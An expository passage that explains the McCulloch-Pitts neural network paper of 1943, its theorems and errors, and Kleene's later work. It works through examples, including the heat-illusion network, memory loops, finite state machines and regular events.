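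Large events can also require one unit to have a huge number of connections, which is unrealistic for a nerve cell. Kleene notes that one can replace a neuron that has a million excitatory contacts by a network in which no neuron has more than a hundred. This adds only two steps to the delay. One can also build the network to follow the structure of a given formula. The delay is then the number of layers of AND and OR in the formula. Negations add no delay, because an inhibitory connection or a unit's silence can represent them.

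Kleene also proved the converse, that the firing of any unit other than an input in a loop-free network depends on a positive definite event. Together, the two results imply that, apart from the delay, the conditions a unit in such a network can signal by firing are exactly the positive definite events.

A network could record a condition in the pattern of activity of many units, so that looking at one unit would miss it. Kleene handles this case by treating the pattern itself as an input. For any property of the whole network's state at one moment, one can add units so that a single unit shows two steps later whether the state had that property. This unit signals the property by firing, or by staying silent if the property also holds when every unit is inactive.

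### Heat from a brief touch of cold

McCulloch and Pitts illustrated their method with an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment and is then taken away, the person feels heat. They wrote that if it stays for longer, the sensation is "only of cold, with no preliminary warmth". The skin has separate receptors for heat and cold. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are the heat and cold receptors, while neurons 3 and 4 fire when the person feels heat and cold. For simplicity, cold has to last two steps before it is felt as cold. The requirements are

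N₃(t) ↔ N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) ↔ N₂(t−2) AND N₂(t−1)

Both formulas are false when all their parts are false, so by Theorem III a network exists. Following the method of Theorem II, McCulloch and Pitts added two intermediate neurons, here called A and B:

A(t) ↔ N₂(t−1)

B(t) ↔ A(t−1) AND NOT N₂(t−1)

N₃(t) ↔ N₁(t−1) OR B(t−1)

N₄(t) ↔ A(t−1) AND N₂(t−1)

Neuron A repeats the cold signal one step later. Neuron B fires when A is active and the receptor is no longer firing, so it detects that the cold has stopped. Substituting backwards, as in Theorem I, returns the two original formulas, and no extra delay is necessary.

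If the cold receptor fires only at step 0 and the heat receptor stays silent, the network behaves as follows.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 (heat felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 (cold felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The illusion is that the person feels heat at step 3 and never feels cold. Two successive pulses, at steps 0 and 1, are the shortest stimulus that produces a sensation of cold.

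| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 (heat felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 (cold felt) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 4 fires at step 2, as it should, but neuron 3 fires at step 4. This happens however long the cold lasts. If the receptor fires at every step from 0 to 9, neuron 4 fires from step 2 to step 10 and neuron 3 fires at step 12. The formula for heat requires a pulse of cold followed by silence, and every cold stimulus ends that way.

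The network therefore gives "no preliminary warmth", since the heat comes after the cold, but the sensation is not "only of cold". The formulas would fit the description if it covered only the time the object is on the skin, but the network would then predict a flash of heat whenever a cold object is removed, which McCulloch and Pitts do not mention. More likely, they overlooked the case. Piccinini writes that when neuron 2 fires twice in a row, the intermediate neurons excite neuron 4 "rather than neuron 3". That is correct for step 2, but neuron 3 still fires two steps later.

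The repair is small. The formula should also require that the receptor was silent before the pulse:

N₃(t) ↔ N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2) AND NOT N₂(t−4)]

This also passes the test in Theorem III. The network needs one more neuron, which repeats A one step later and inhibits B. A single pulse still produces heat at step 3, but a longer stimulus produces only cold.

The mistake does not affect the theorems, because Theorem II guarantees a network that matches the formula, and the paper's network does. The method cannot test whether the formula matches what people feel. McCulloch and Pitts used the example to argue that what a person perceives depends on the structure of the network between the senses and the sensation. They did not present this network as the real cause of the illusion, and said that different assumptions about the receptors would lead to different networks.

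### Changing the rules for neurons

Theorems IV to VI deal with rules of excitation that differ from the 1943 assumptions. McCulloch and Pitts call two rules equivalent if networks can realise the same expressions under both, even if this takes different networks or a different number of steps. Kleene thought it noteworthy that the alternative models can produce only the same behaviour as the original, since physiologists could not yet say which model was closest to the truth.

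In Theorem IV, McCulloch and Pitts prove that absolute inhibition is equivalent to relative inhibition, which subtracts from a neuron's excitation instead of blocking the neuron. To replace relative inhibition with absolute, they write out the firing condition under the relative rule and observe that it is a temporal propositional expression. The condition passes the test in Theorem III because a neuron with a positive threshold does not fire when all its inputs are silent. By Theorem II, a network with absolute inhibition can therefore implement the same condition.

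Theorem VI deals with impulses that arrive at different times. Physiologists had observed temporal summation, in which two impulses in quick succession have an effect that one alone does not. They had also observed facilitation, in which earlier activity makes a later stimulus more effective. The 1943 neuron adds up only impulses that arrive together, which is called spatial summation. A network can still combine impulses from different times by sending the earlier one through a chain of neurons that repeat it, so that it arrives at the same moment as the later one. The cold-sensation neuron in the heat example works this way, because it receives one signal directly from the receptor and another through A. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that temporal summation in a large network does not show that individual neurons add up impulses over time.

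Theorem V deals with extinction, in which a neuron becomes harder to excite for a while after it has fired. McCulloch and Pitts describe this as a temporary change in threshold. The threshold is raised by b₁ one step after the neuron fires, by b₂ two steps after, and so on, until the increase falls to zero after M steps. To reproduce this with fixed thresholds, they run M chains from the neuron back to itself, containing 1, 2, …, M neurons. The last neuron in the chain of length j makes bⱼ inhibitory synapses on the original neuron. This construction uses relative inhibition, which Theorem IV allows them to replace with absolute inhibition. To reproduce absolute inhibition with extinction, they draw a circuit whose output repeats neuron 2 two steps later, unless neuron 1 fired one step before neuron 2.

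The chains return to the neuron they started from, so they are loops by the paper's definition, although the theorem appears in the part on networks without loops. No loop-free construction could replace them. Suppose a neuron cannot fire on two successive steps and an input excites it at every step once the input begins. If the input begins at step 0, the neuron fires at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and if it begins at step 1, the neuron fires at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. A loop-free network cannot reproduce this difference indefinitely, because its output depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, and once the input has been active for longer than that, those steps are the same whenever it began.

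Extinction therefore lets a network without loops between its neurons do things that a loop-free network of neurons as defined in 1943 cannot. Neurons with and without extinction are equivalent only if the replacement network may contain loops. Rojas includes this condition when he writes that networks with changing thresholds are equivalent to networks with fixed ones "whenever recursion is allowed". Theorem VII, on synapses altered by learning, also relies on loops.

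## Networks with loops in the 1943 paper

### The smallest memory

The smallest network that can record an event permanently has one input, N, and one unit, M. N excites M, M also excites itself, and either signal is enough to make M fire:

M(t) ↔ N(t−1) OR M(t−1)

Suppose that M is silent at step 0 and that N fires only at step 2.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
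| N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

N makes M fire at step 3, and M then keeps itself firing for ever. So M fires at step t exactly when there is an earlier step at which N fired. No temporal propositional expression can represent this condition, because the earlier step may be any distance back. Logicians write it with a quantifier, a phrase like "there is" or "for every".

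A network without loops cannot do this, and making its chains of connections longer only postpones the forgetting. Chains would only need to last an animal's lifetime, but Kleene calculated that even this would take too many neurons. With steps of half a millisecond, a chain that carries a signal from the age of ten to the age of sixty needs more than a trillion neurons, and a human brain has fewer than a hundred billion. His example was Solomon Grundy, from the nursery rhyme, who burns his hand on the stove on Monday. Without loops, one network would have to keep him away from the stove on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. If he lived longer than his chains could carry a signal, he would forget one day of his early life for every further day he lived. Kleene concluded that a realistic theory needs loops, though he doubted that even networks with loops could hold everything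 people remember.

This description of M assumes that M was silent at the start. If the network had no first step, M could be firing now because it had always been firing, even if N had never fired. Kleene therefore gave his networks a first step and fixed the state of every unit at that step. McCulloch and Pitts did not fix the starting state and instead included it in their solution.

The starting state matters even more for a unit that needs both signals:

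M(t) ↔ N(t−1) AND M(t−1)

If M is active at step 0, it keeps firing as long as N fires at every step, and the first gap in N's firing silences it permanently. If M starts silent, it never fires. Kleene showed that no other arrangement of units avoids this limitation when N is the only input. Suppose that every unit starts silent and that N is silent at the first step too. At the next step every unit is still silent, so the network is in the same state as at the start and responds to later impulses as if the gap had never happened. Either some unit must be active at the start, or a second input must activate the network.

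When the OR version of M fires, an observer can infer that N fired at some time, but not when, because the loop does not preserve the date. Nor can an observer tell from an OR unit's firing which of its inputs caused it. In the last part of their paper, McCulloch and Pitts concluded from such losses of information that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". They also observed that one can calculate a network's next state from its present one, but often not its previous one, and concluded that a psychiatrist can take comfort, because "for prognosis, history is never necessary". That follows only for a psychiatrist who knows how the patient's neurons are connected and which are firing. For anyone else, the patient's history is among the best evidence about the network's present state.

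### Replacing a synapse that learns

By Theorem VII, a fixed network with loops can take the place of a network whose synapses change. McCulloch and Pitts considered the simplest kind of learning, in which a connection from neuron 1 to neuron 3 has no effect at first. If the connection is active when something else makes neuron 3 fire, it becomes an ordinary connection and can excite neuron 3 from then on. Suppose that neuron 1 responds to a bell, neuron 2 responds to food, and neuron 3 makes a dog's mouth water. The required behaviour is

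N₃(t) ↔ N₂(t−1) OR [N₁(t−1) AND there is a step x before t with N₁(x) AND N₂(x)]

Neuron 3 always fires after food. It fires after the bell alone only if bell and food have come together at some time.

A self-exciting unit can supply the "there is" part. In the following version, unit L starts firing once neurons 1 and 2 have fired together, and then keeps itself going:

L(t) ↔ [N₁(t−1) AND N₂(t−1)] OR L(t−1)

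N₃(t) ↔ N₂(t−1) OR [N₁(t−1) AND L(t−1)]

Each line describes a single threshold unit with threshold 2. The input that is sufficient by itself has weight 2, and the other two have weight 1.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (bell) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 (food) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 (response) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

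The bell at step 0 produces no response. The bell and the food come together at step 2, and after that the bell alone at step 4 makes neuron 3 fire at step 5, even though no connection has changed.

McCulloch and Pitts warned that formal equivalence is not a factual explanation, and their warning is especially relevant here. The lesson exists only in the activity of L, so anything that silences L for a single step erases it, whereas they believed that real learning survives even a coma. They needed the theorem to justify their assumption that a network's structure never changes. Their proof covers only connections that appear once and stay, and they add that the loss of an inhibitory synapse works the same way. The proof does not cover forgetting or synapses that strengthen gradually.

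### Calculating what a network with loops does

Part III takes up the two problems again for networks with loops. To calculate what a given network does, McCulloch and Pitts began with a set of units they called a cyclic set. In a network of order p, it consists of p units whose removal leaves no loops. The method of Theorem I gives every other unit a temporal propositional expression in terms of the inputs and the cyclic set. They then had to find out when the units in the cyclic set fire.

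Each of these units depends on the inputs and on the cyclic set at various earlier steps. McCulloch and Pitts substituted the firing conditions into one another until they believed that every reference to the cyclic set went back the same number of steps, n. Since each of the p units in the set is either firing or silent, the set has 2^p joint states. Two units, for example, have four: neither fires, only the first fires, only the second fires, or both fire. The joint state at any time then follows from the joint state n steps earlier and the inputs since.

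Repeating this argument back to the start gives the paper's formula (9). In words, the cyclic set is in a given joint state at time t exactly when a sequence of joint states leads from the actual starting state to the given one, using only moves that the inputs allow. By Theorem VIII, (9) and the expressions for the remaining units together form a solution of the network.

The self-exciting OR unit M is a cyclic set of one unit, with two joint states, and n is 1. While N is silent, M keeps its current state. When N fires, M fires at the next step, and no input ever makes it silent again. If M starts silent and N fires only at step 2, the only permitted sequence of states for M from step 0 to step 4 is silent, silent, silent, firing, firing.

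Formula (9) is correct but much less informative than the solution of a loop-free network, for which Theorem I produces a formula of fixed length that contains only inputs. Formula (9) is closer to an instruction to run the network. It does not by itself give the short description of M, that N has fired at some earlier step.

The argument also contains a mistake, because the substitutions do not always bring the references to the same step. Suppose that unit A repeats unit 1, unit C repeats unit A, and unit 1 fires if either A or C fired one step earlier. Unit 1 then lies on a loop of two steps and on a loop of three:

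N₁(t) ↔ N₁(t−2) OR N₁(t−3)

Removing unit 1 breaks both loops, so unit 1 forms a cyclic set by itself. McCulloch and Pitts allowed only one delay between any two units of the cyclic set, including between a unit and itself, but unit 1 has two delays to itself. They took n to be the least common multiple of the delays, which would be 6 here. If their method worked, whether unit 1 fires at step 0 would determine whether it fires at step 6.

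| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, if all three units start silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1, if only A starts active | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is silent at step 0 in both cases, yet at step 6 it is silent in one and firing in the other. The state of the cyclic set leaves out the impulses still travelling round the loops, so Theorem VIII is false as it stands. Including every unit of the network in the joint state, as Kleene's later theory does, fixes the problem because each state then depends on the one immediately before it.

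### Which behaviours some network can produce

The reverse problem is to find which specifications a network with loops can meet. McCulloch and Pitts first required that two input histories that agree up to a given time produce the same response at that time, since no network can respond to future inputs. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient.

Each unit of a network divides all possible input histories into those after which it fires and those after which it does not. McCulloch and Pitts called a series of classes of histories "prehensible" if some network has, for each class, a unit that fires after exactly the histories in that class. Theorem IX is an attempt at a necessary and sufficient condition for a series to be prehensible. Roughly, the condition is that one can tell which classes a history belongs to from a fixed length of recent input and the classes to which the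 earlier part of the history belonged, so the network has to keep only the history's classes and not the whole history.

The idea is sound and resembles what Kleene later proved, but the condition is hardly usable. McCulloch and Pitts admitted that applying it means searching through about 2^(2^n) classes. If n is the number of classes in the specification, that means 65,536 classes to search when the specification has four, and more than four billion when it has five.

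They therefore added Theorem X, a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. It describes a set of expressions, K, every one of which some network can realise. K contains all temporal propositional expressions. If P(t) is in K, so are

- "P has been true at some step up to t";
- "P has been true at every step up to t".

K also contains expressions that are true at regular intervals, such as "t leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3". Members of K can replace the elementary statements in other members to form more complicated conditions, such as "input 1 has fired at some step after input 2 had fired".

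The proof needs only three small devices. For "at some step", P excites a unit that also excites itself, as in the smallest memory. For "at every step", the unit fires only when it receives both its own signal and P, and it must start active. For regular intervals, n units form a ring in which each excites the next. If one unit is active at the start, a single impulse goes round the ring, and each unit fires once every n steps.

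McCulloch and Pitts thought that Theorem X "probably covers most practical purposes". It does not cover a turnstile. A single 1943 neuron with a loop can record whether a turnstile is unlocked, if the coin excites it, it excites itself, and a push inhibits it:

M(t) ↔ [coin(t−1) OR M(t−1)] AND NOT push(t−1)

No expression in K describes this behaviour. An "at some step" unit can switch on only once, and an "at every step" unit can switch off only once. An expression contains finitely many of these units, so they all eventually stop changing. From then on, the value of the expression depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs and on the counting rings. Suppose people now leave long gaps between coins and pushes, each lasting a whole number of turns of every ring. The recent inputs and the rings are the same at the end of a gap after a coin as at the end of a gap after a push. The expression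 therefore has the same value in both cases, although the turnstile is unlocked after a coin and locked after a push.

The operations that generate K lack a memory that can be reset. McCulloch and Pitts could have included one, since they had just proposed a loop that one input starts and another stops as a substitute for a spontaneously active neuron.

### Kleene's counterexample

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that they had presented the argument "very sketchily" for lack of space, and they promised a longer version. Piccinini calls their treatment of loops "almost impenetrable" and reports that every commentator has complained about it, beginning with Fitch in a 1944 review. In *Comments on A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the computer scientist Michael Arbib praises the rest of the paper but describes this part as incomplete, hard to read and full of errors.

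Even McCulloch had trouble with the paper's treatment of loops. In an exchange that appears alongside Arbib's comments, he said that loops required "modular mathematics", the arithmetic of remainders, which Pitts knew and he did not. He blamed Carnap's notation and compared using it to "trying to do long division with Roman numerals". When he reread the paper, he struggled to work out what the proof was.

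The computer scientist Manuel Blum, in *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent*, credits the paper with proving that all neural networks correspond to logical expressions and vice versa. Theorems I and II justify this claim for networks without loops. For networks with loops, it would depend on Theorems VIII and IX, and Blum does not mention the difficulties with them.

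Kleene had a specific objection. He drew a network in which a unit P fires only if the input N has fired at every step and two other units, M₁ and M₂, were both active at the start. The following formulas produce this behaviour:

M₁(t) ↔ N(t−1) AND M₁(t−1)

M₂(t) ↔ N(t−1) AND M₂(t−1)

P(t) ↔ N(t−1) AND M₁(t−1) AND M₂(t−1)

Kleene took McCulloch and Pitts's solution to imply that the starting condition for any unit's firing is the activity of one suitably chosen unit. In this network one unit is not enough, because P fires only if both M₁ and M₂ were active at the start.

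Kleene directed this objection at the line printed directly after (9), not at (9) itself. Formula (9) refers to the initial joint state of the cyclic set, which here consists of M₁ and M₂. "Both active" is one of its four joint states. If the network starts in that state and N never fails, M₁ and M₂ both stay active and P fires. If only M₁ starts active, the two are never active together and P does not fire. Formula (9) therefore gives the right answer for Kleene's network.

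McCulloch and Pitts introduced the next line as a "less exact" way of writing (9). It replaces the symbol for a joint state with N and a subscript, which elsewhere in the paper means that a single neuron fires. Taken literally, the line requires only one unit to be active at the start, and Kleene's network is a counterexample. But the subscript can be any number up to 2^p, or 1,024 for a cyclic set of ten units, while the set has only p units. The subscript must therefore be the number of a joint state, so the fault is most likely a slip of notation.

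Kleene's example therefore does not refute (9), but a network with loops of two different lengths does. Kleene called his counterexample only "apparent", but he wrote that it "has discouraged us from further attempts to decipher Part III". He also avoided the word "prehensible" because he had not understood its definition, and he developed his own theory of loops from scratch.

### Turing machines and universal computation

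Part III ends with a single paragraph on computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an unlimited tape, divided into a row of squares, and a control unit that has finitely many states. At each step the control unit reads one square, may write a symbol on it, moves to a neighbouring square and changes its own state, all by fixed rules. Turing called a number computable if such a machine can print its digits one after another without end.

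McCulloch and Pitts considered a network with a tape, inputs that read the tape, and outputs that write on it and move it. They claimed that such networks can compute exactly the numbers that Turing machines can. Without a tape, they wrote, networks with loops can compute some of these numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". They called these claims "easily shown" but gave no proof. Piccinini points out that they did not even define what it means for a network to compute a number.

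On one natural definition, the claim about networks without a tape has a short proof. Suppose a network has no inputs and one of its units produces a binary digit at each step, 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. A network of m units has 2^m states, so within 2^m steps it must return to an earlier state, and from there it repeats the same sequence of states forever. Its digits therefore end in a repeating pattern, so the number they represent is a fraction. For example, two units that excite each other, with one of them active at the start, can produce 0.010101…, which is one third in binary. The digits of √2 never settle into a repeating pattern, so no such network can produce them, but a Turing machine can.

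With a tape, the network only has to act as the control unit. Proving the claims about Turing machines requires a general method for building a network to follow any given finite table of states and rules, and the paper does not contain a workable method. Theorem X is too weak for this, as the turnstile shows. Arbib published a full treatment of these claims in 1961.

McCulloch and Pitts valued these claims because they seemed to offer "a psychological justification" of Turing's definition. They wrote that a Turing machine can compute any number an organism can, and conversely. Piccinini objects that this assumes that brains have the same limits as their networks, and that those are also the limits of people doing calculations. To compute everything a Turing machine can, an organism would also need unlimited time and something to serve as an unlimited tape. Their paragraph also mistakenly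 lists Kleene's "primitive recursiveness" as equivalent to Turing's definition. The primitive recursive functions are only some of the functions that Turing machines can compute, and the equivalent notion is general recursiveness.

Later writers have treated this paragraph as a theorem about universal computation, the ability to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. In a 2000 paper quoted by Piccinini, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev write that McCulloch and Pitts proved that sufficiently large networks of simple units have this ability. The 1943 paper contains no such proof, and McCulloch and Pitts claimed that networks without a tape lack this ability. McCulloch helped to spread the error. In a 1948 letter, also quoted by Piccinini, he wrote that the 1943 paper shows that "such nets can compute any computable number", without mentioning the tape.

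Some weaker statements are true. For example, Rojas's two-layer networks can compute any logical function of a fixed number of inputs. A task with more inputs may need a larger network, whereas one universal Turing machine can handle tasks of every size because its tape never runs out. Koch and Segev also wrote that a network can perform any computation that a digital computer can. This is true of any particular computer, because a real computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite state machine, which a large enough network can imitate. But this assumes that a network can be built for every finite state machine, which McCulloch and Pitts did not prove.

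## From a network to a finite state machine

Every McCulloch-Pitts network is a finite state machine. At each time step a unit either fires or stays silent, so n units have 2ⁿ possible joint states. Whether a unit fires depends only on which units and inputs were active one step earlier, so the present joint state and inputs determine the next joint state. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ input combinations, so the network's behavior can be fully described by a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ᵏ columns that lists the next joint state for each combination of joint state and inputs.

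The joint states here cover every unit, not only the cyclic set as in McCulloch and Pitts (1943), so the table grows quickly as units are added. Thirty units have more than a billion joint states, though a network may never enter most of them.

### A detector of two successive pulses

Take a network with one input, N, and two units:

A(t+1) ↔ N(t)

B(t+1) ↔ A(t) AND N(t)

Unit A repeats the input one step later. Unit B, the output unit, fires when the input and A are active together. In the table below, the first digit of each state is for A and the second for B, so 10 means A is firing and B is silent.

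| Present state | Output | Next state if N is silent | Next state if N fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 1 | 00 | 10 |

From silence, one pulse takes the network to 10 and a second pulse takes it to 11. It stays there as long as the pulses continue, and a single silent step returns it to 00. No entry in the last two columns is 01, because B fires only if N fired one step earlier, and in that case A fires too. The network can be in state 01 only if it starts there, so three of the four states are reachable from silence.

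The output depends only on the present state, so this is a Moore machine. Any network whose output is the firing of one of its units is also a Moore machine, because the joint state includes whether that unit is firing.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State | 00 | 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 00 |
| Output (B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

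The single pulse at step 1 produces no output. The three pulses at steps 3, 4 and 5 contain two successive pairs, and B fires once for each. A Moore machine needs at least three states to detect such pairs. States 00 and 10 have the same output, but a pulse leads to an output of 0 from state 00 and 1 from state 10, so they cannot be merged.

### Events and the length of the past

The translation shows that networks are finite state machines, but not which tasks such machines can perform. Kleene worked on that question in August 1951 and wrote up his results in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy included a revised version in their 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. Kleene asked which events a network can respond to by firing a given unit, and more generally which events any finite automaton can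 respond to by entering one of a given set of states.

Kleene used "event" to mean any property of the input up to the present. The definite events of loop-free networks concern a fixed number of recent steps, but other events, such as "N has fired at some time", concern the whole past. With one input, each possible past is a string of 0s and 1s, and an event is a set of such strings. Leung (2010), in *Regular Languages and Finite Automata*, reprints parts of the 1956 version and notes that textbooks now call such a set a language.

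A machine represents an event if its state after any input history shows whether the event has occurred. A machine with r states sorts all possible input histories into at most r classes. If two histories lead to the same state, the machine will respond identically to whatever input comes next.

This works only if the past has a beginning. Otherwise, a self-exciting unit could be firing because it had always been firing. Kleene proved that every network with an infinite past has this kind of problem, so such a network can represent only definite events. Loops would then add nothing, since loop-free networks can already represent those events.

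His proof starts from an event that is not definite, which means that for some infinite past, no stretch of recent input, however long, settles whether the event has occurred. Suppose it has. Then for any number of steps u, the event has not occurred in some other past with the same last u inputs, and this past must leave the network in a "no" state. So for every u, some sequence of network states fits the last u inputs and ends in "no". Because the network has finitely many states, a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees a single infinite sequence of states that fits the entire original past and ends in "no". The network can therefore be in a "no" state although the event has occurred. If the event has not occurred, the same argument leads to a false "yes".

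### Setting the starting state

A network with a finite past needs a starting state, and starting with every unit silent, the obvious choice, can cause errors. Kleene illustrated this with a story about robots for the navy of "Tuvia". Each robot was to abandon ship if it had smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. The navy installed the robots in harbour and switched them on, and three time steps later they all went overboard. Their units were silent because they had just been switched on, but three hours without smelling a rat would have left them in the same state.

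Kleene called such a false signal a hallucination. If all units start silent, a network for a definite event avoids hallucinations if and only if the event requires some input to fire at its first step. The robots' event begins with an absence, so it does not meet this condition. One remedy is to add a unit that is active from the start and excites itself. The designer then adds a condition to the event: this unit must already have been firing at the event's first step, which means that the network has been running long enough.

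This remedy needs an active unit at the start, and Kleene thought it more natural for a nervous system to begin in silence. He therefore designed a starting circuit that uses an additional input, K, to produce the required state. Two units with the following formulas have the effect he wanted:

L₁(t) ↔ K(t−1) AND NOT L₂(t−1)

L₂(t) ↔ K(t−1) OR L₂(t−1)

When K first fires, L₁ and L₂ both fire one step later. L₂ then keeps itself firing and inhibits L₁, so L₁ fires only once, however often K fires. The designer gives L₁ the same outgoing connections as the units that should have been active at the start, so its single impulse has the same effect as theirs would have had. The circuit also has to delay every other input by one step and block it until K has fired.

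Suppose that the network must signal that N has fired at every step since K first fired. The original network for "N has fired at every step" is a unit M that needs both N and its own previous firing, and it must start active. With the starting circuit, a delayed copy of the input, N′, replaces N, and L₁ can stand in for M's own signal:

N′(t) ↔ N(t−1) AND [K(t−1) OR L₂(t−1)]

M(t) ↔ N′(t−1) AND [M(t−1) OR L₁(t−1)]

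| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap in N at step 1 makes no difference, because K has not yet fired. M fires at steps 4 to 6, two steps after the unbroken run of pulses at steps 2 to 4. Because of the gap at step 5, M never fires again after step 6. If something in the environment makes K fire at the first step, the network covers the whole past. Kleene wanted to establish what was possible before looking for more natural mechanisms, and he did not think that brains contain such circuits.

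### Regular events

Kleene next described a class of events that he called regular. He started with the definite events, some of which may be required to begin at the network's first step, and built further events from them with three operations.

| Operation | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Either | E ∨ F | E has occurred or F has occurred |
| One after the other | EF | F occurred, and E came immediately after it |
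| Repetition | E∗F | F occurred, and E then came zero or more times in a row |

The notation lists events in reverse order, so the rightmost event happened first. An event is regular if one can build it from definite events with finitely many uses of these operations. In the memorandum, Kleene invited readers to suggest a more descriptive word than "regular", but the word stayed, and such events are now called regular languages.

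To translate ordinary descriptions into this notation, let N stand for a step at which the input fires, N̄ for a step at which it is silent, and I for any step at all. A small zero marks an event that begins at the network's first step. "N has fired at least twice" becomes

I∗NI∗N

The expression, read from right to left, means that N fires, any number of steps pass, N fires again, and any number of steps pass. The first N has no zero on it, so anything may have happened before that firing.

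"N has fired an odd number of times" takes more work. Kleene first wrote an expression for "N has fired exactly once", here called M₁:

M₁ = N̄∗N⁰ ∨ N̄∗NN̄∗N̄⁰

In the first half, N fires at the first step and is silent from then on. In the second half, N is silent at the first step and perhaps for some time after it, then fires once, and then is silent again. An odd number of pulses is one pulse followed by any number of further pairs:

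(N̄∗NN̄∗N)∗M₁

The bracket describes one pair, with silence of any length after each pulse. In modern notation, with time running forwards, 1 for a pulse and 0 for silence, the same event is 0∗10∗(10∗10∗)∗. The modern star applies to a single expression and allows zero repetitions, which gives an empty string. Kleene's star is always followed by a second event because he required every event to last at least one step.

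### Kleene's theorem

The theorem has two halves. For every regular event, there is a McCulloch-Pitts network that, when started in a suitable state, makes one particular unit fire two steps after the end of an input if and only if the event has occurred. Conversely, for any finite state machine that starts in a fixed state, the inputs that bring it to a given state form a regular event. Kleene found the second half first, choosing his three operations because that proof needed them, and then checked whether networks could carry them out.

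To prove the first half, he built the network by following the structure of the expression. The definite events need only the two-layer circuits he had constructed for networks without loops. For "E or F", both networks receive the same inputs, and one output unit replaces their two. For "F, then E", the output of F's network becomes an additional input to E's network, and E can begin only when that signal arrives. For repetition, the output of E's network also feeds this additional input, so each completed E allows another to begin. Of the three constructions, only repetition adds a loop.

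The delays make the proof harder than this outline suggests. F's network signals two steps after F ends, and by then E is already in its second step. The network for E therefore has to check for the signal at its second step, which is impossible if E begins with a definite event that is only one step long. Kleene solved this by regrouping the expression into longer pieces. Repeating E any number of times, for instance, is the same as repeating the pair EE any number of times, with or without one extra E:

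E∗F = (EE)∗F ∨ (EE)∗EF

He proved that one can regroup any expression in this way, except those for events that last only a single step, which need no additional input. The resulting network can be much larger than necessary. For example, a single self-exciting unit can represent "N has fired at some time" with a delay of only one step.

The proof of the second half is by induction on the number of states. A small example is a machine that tracks whether the number of pulses so far is even or odd. It has two states, EVEN and ODD, and starts in EVEN. A pulse switches it to the other state, and a silent step leaves it where it is. To describe every input that leaves the machine in ODD, the proof divides the machine's path at each visit to EVEN.

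- Between one visit to EVEN and the next, the input is either a single 0, or a 1, any number of 0s, and another 1.
- After the last visit to EVEN, the input is a 1 followed by any number of 0s.

The complete description is therefore (0 ∨ 10∗1)∗10∗, in forward notation.

In a larger machine, the path between two consecutive visits to the starting state passes only through the other states. These form a machine with one state fewer, so by the induction hypothesis a regular expression describes each such stretch. The whole path consists of repeated round trips followed by a last stretch, which is absent if the target is the starting state, so the whole path is regular too. Kleene's own version uses states that include the current input, and in the final expression he replaces each state with the input it contains.

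The expression from the two-state machine differs from the one Kleene wrote by hand for the same event, but both are correct. Kleene acknowledged that his proof usually produces expressions far more complicated than necessary. He asked whether there was a general procedure for deciding if two expressions describe the same event, and left the question open.

Together, the two halves imply that McCulloch-Pitts networks can represent every event that any finite state machine can. One can turn the machine into an expression and the expression into a network, although a direct construction is much simpler. Kleene allowed his machines to have parts with any finite number of states, which may influence one another by any rule that depends only on the states one step earlier. A neuron with r synapses that learning can switch on permanently is such a part, with 2ʳ⁺¹ states, since the neuron is firing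 or silent and each synapse is on or off. The theorem thus covers McCulloch and Pitts's substitute for learning synapses, along with their other results on alternative kinds of neuron, without a separate argument for each.

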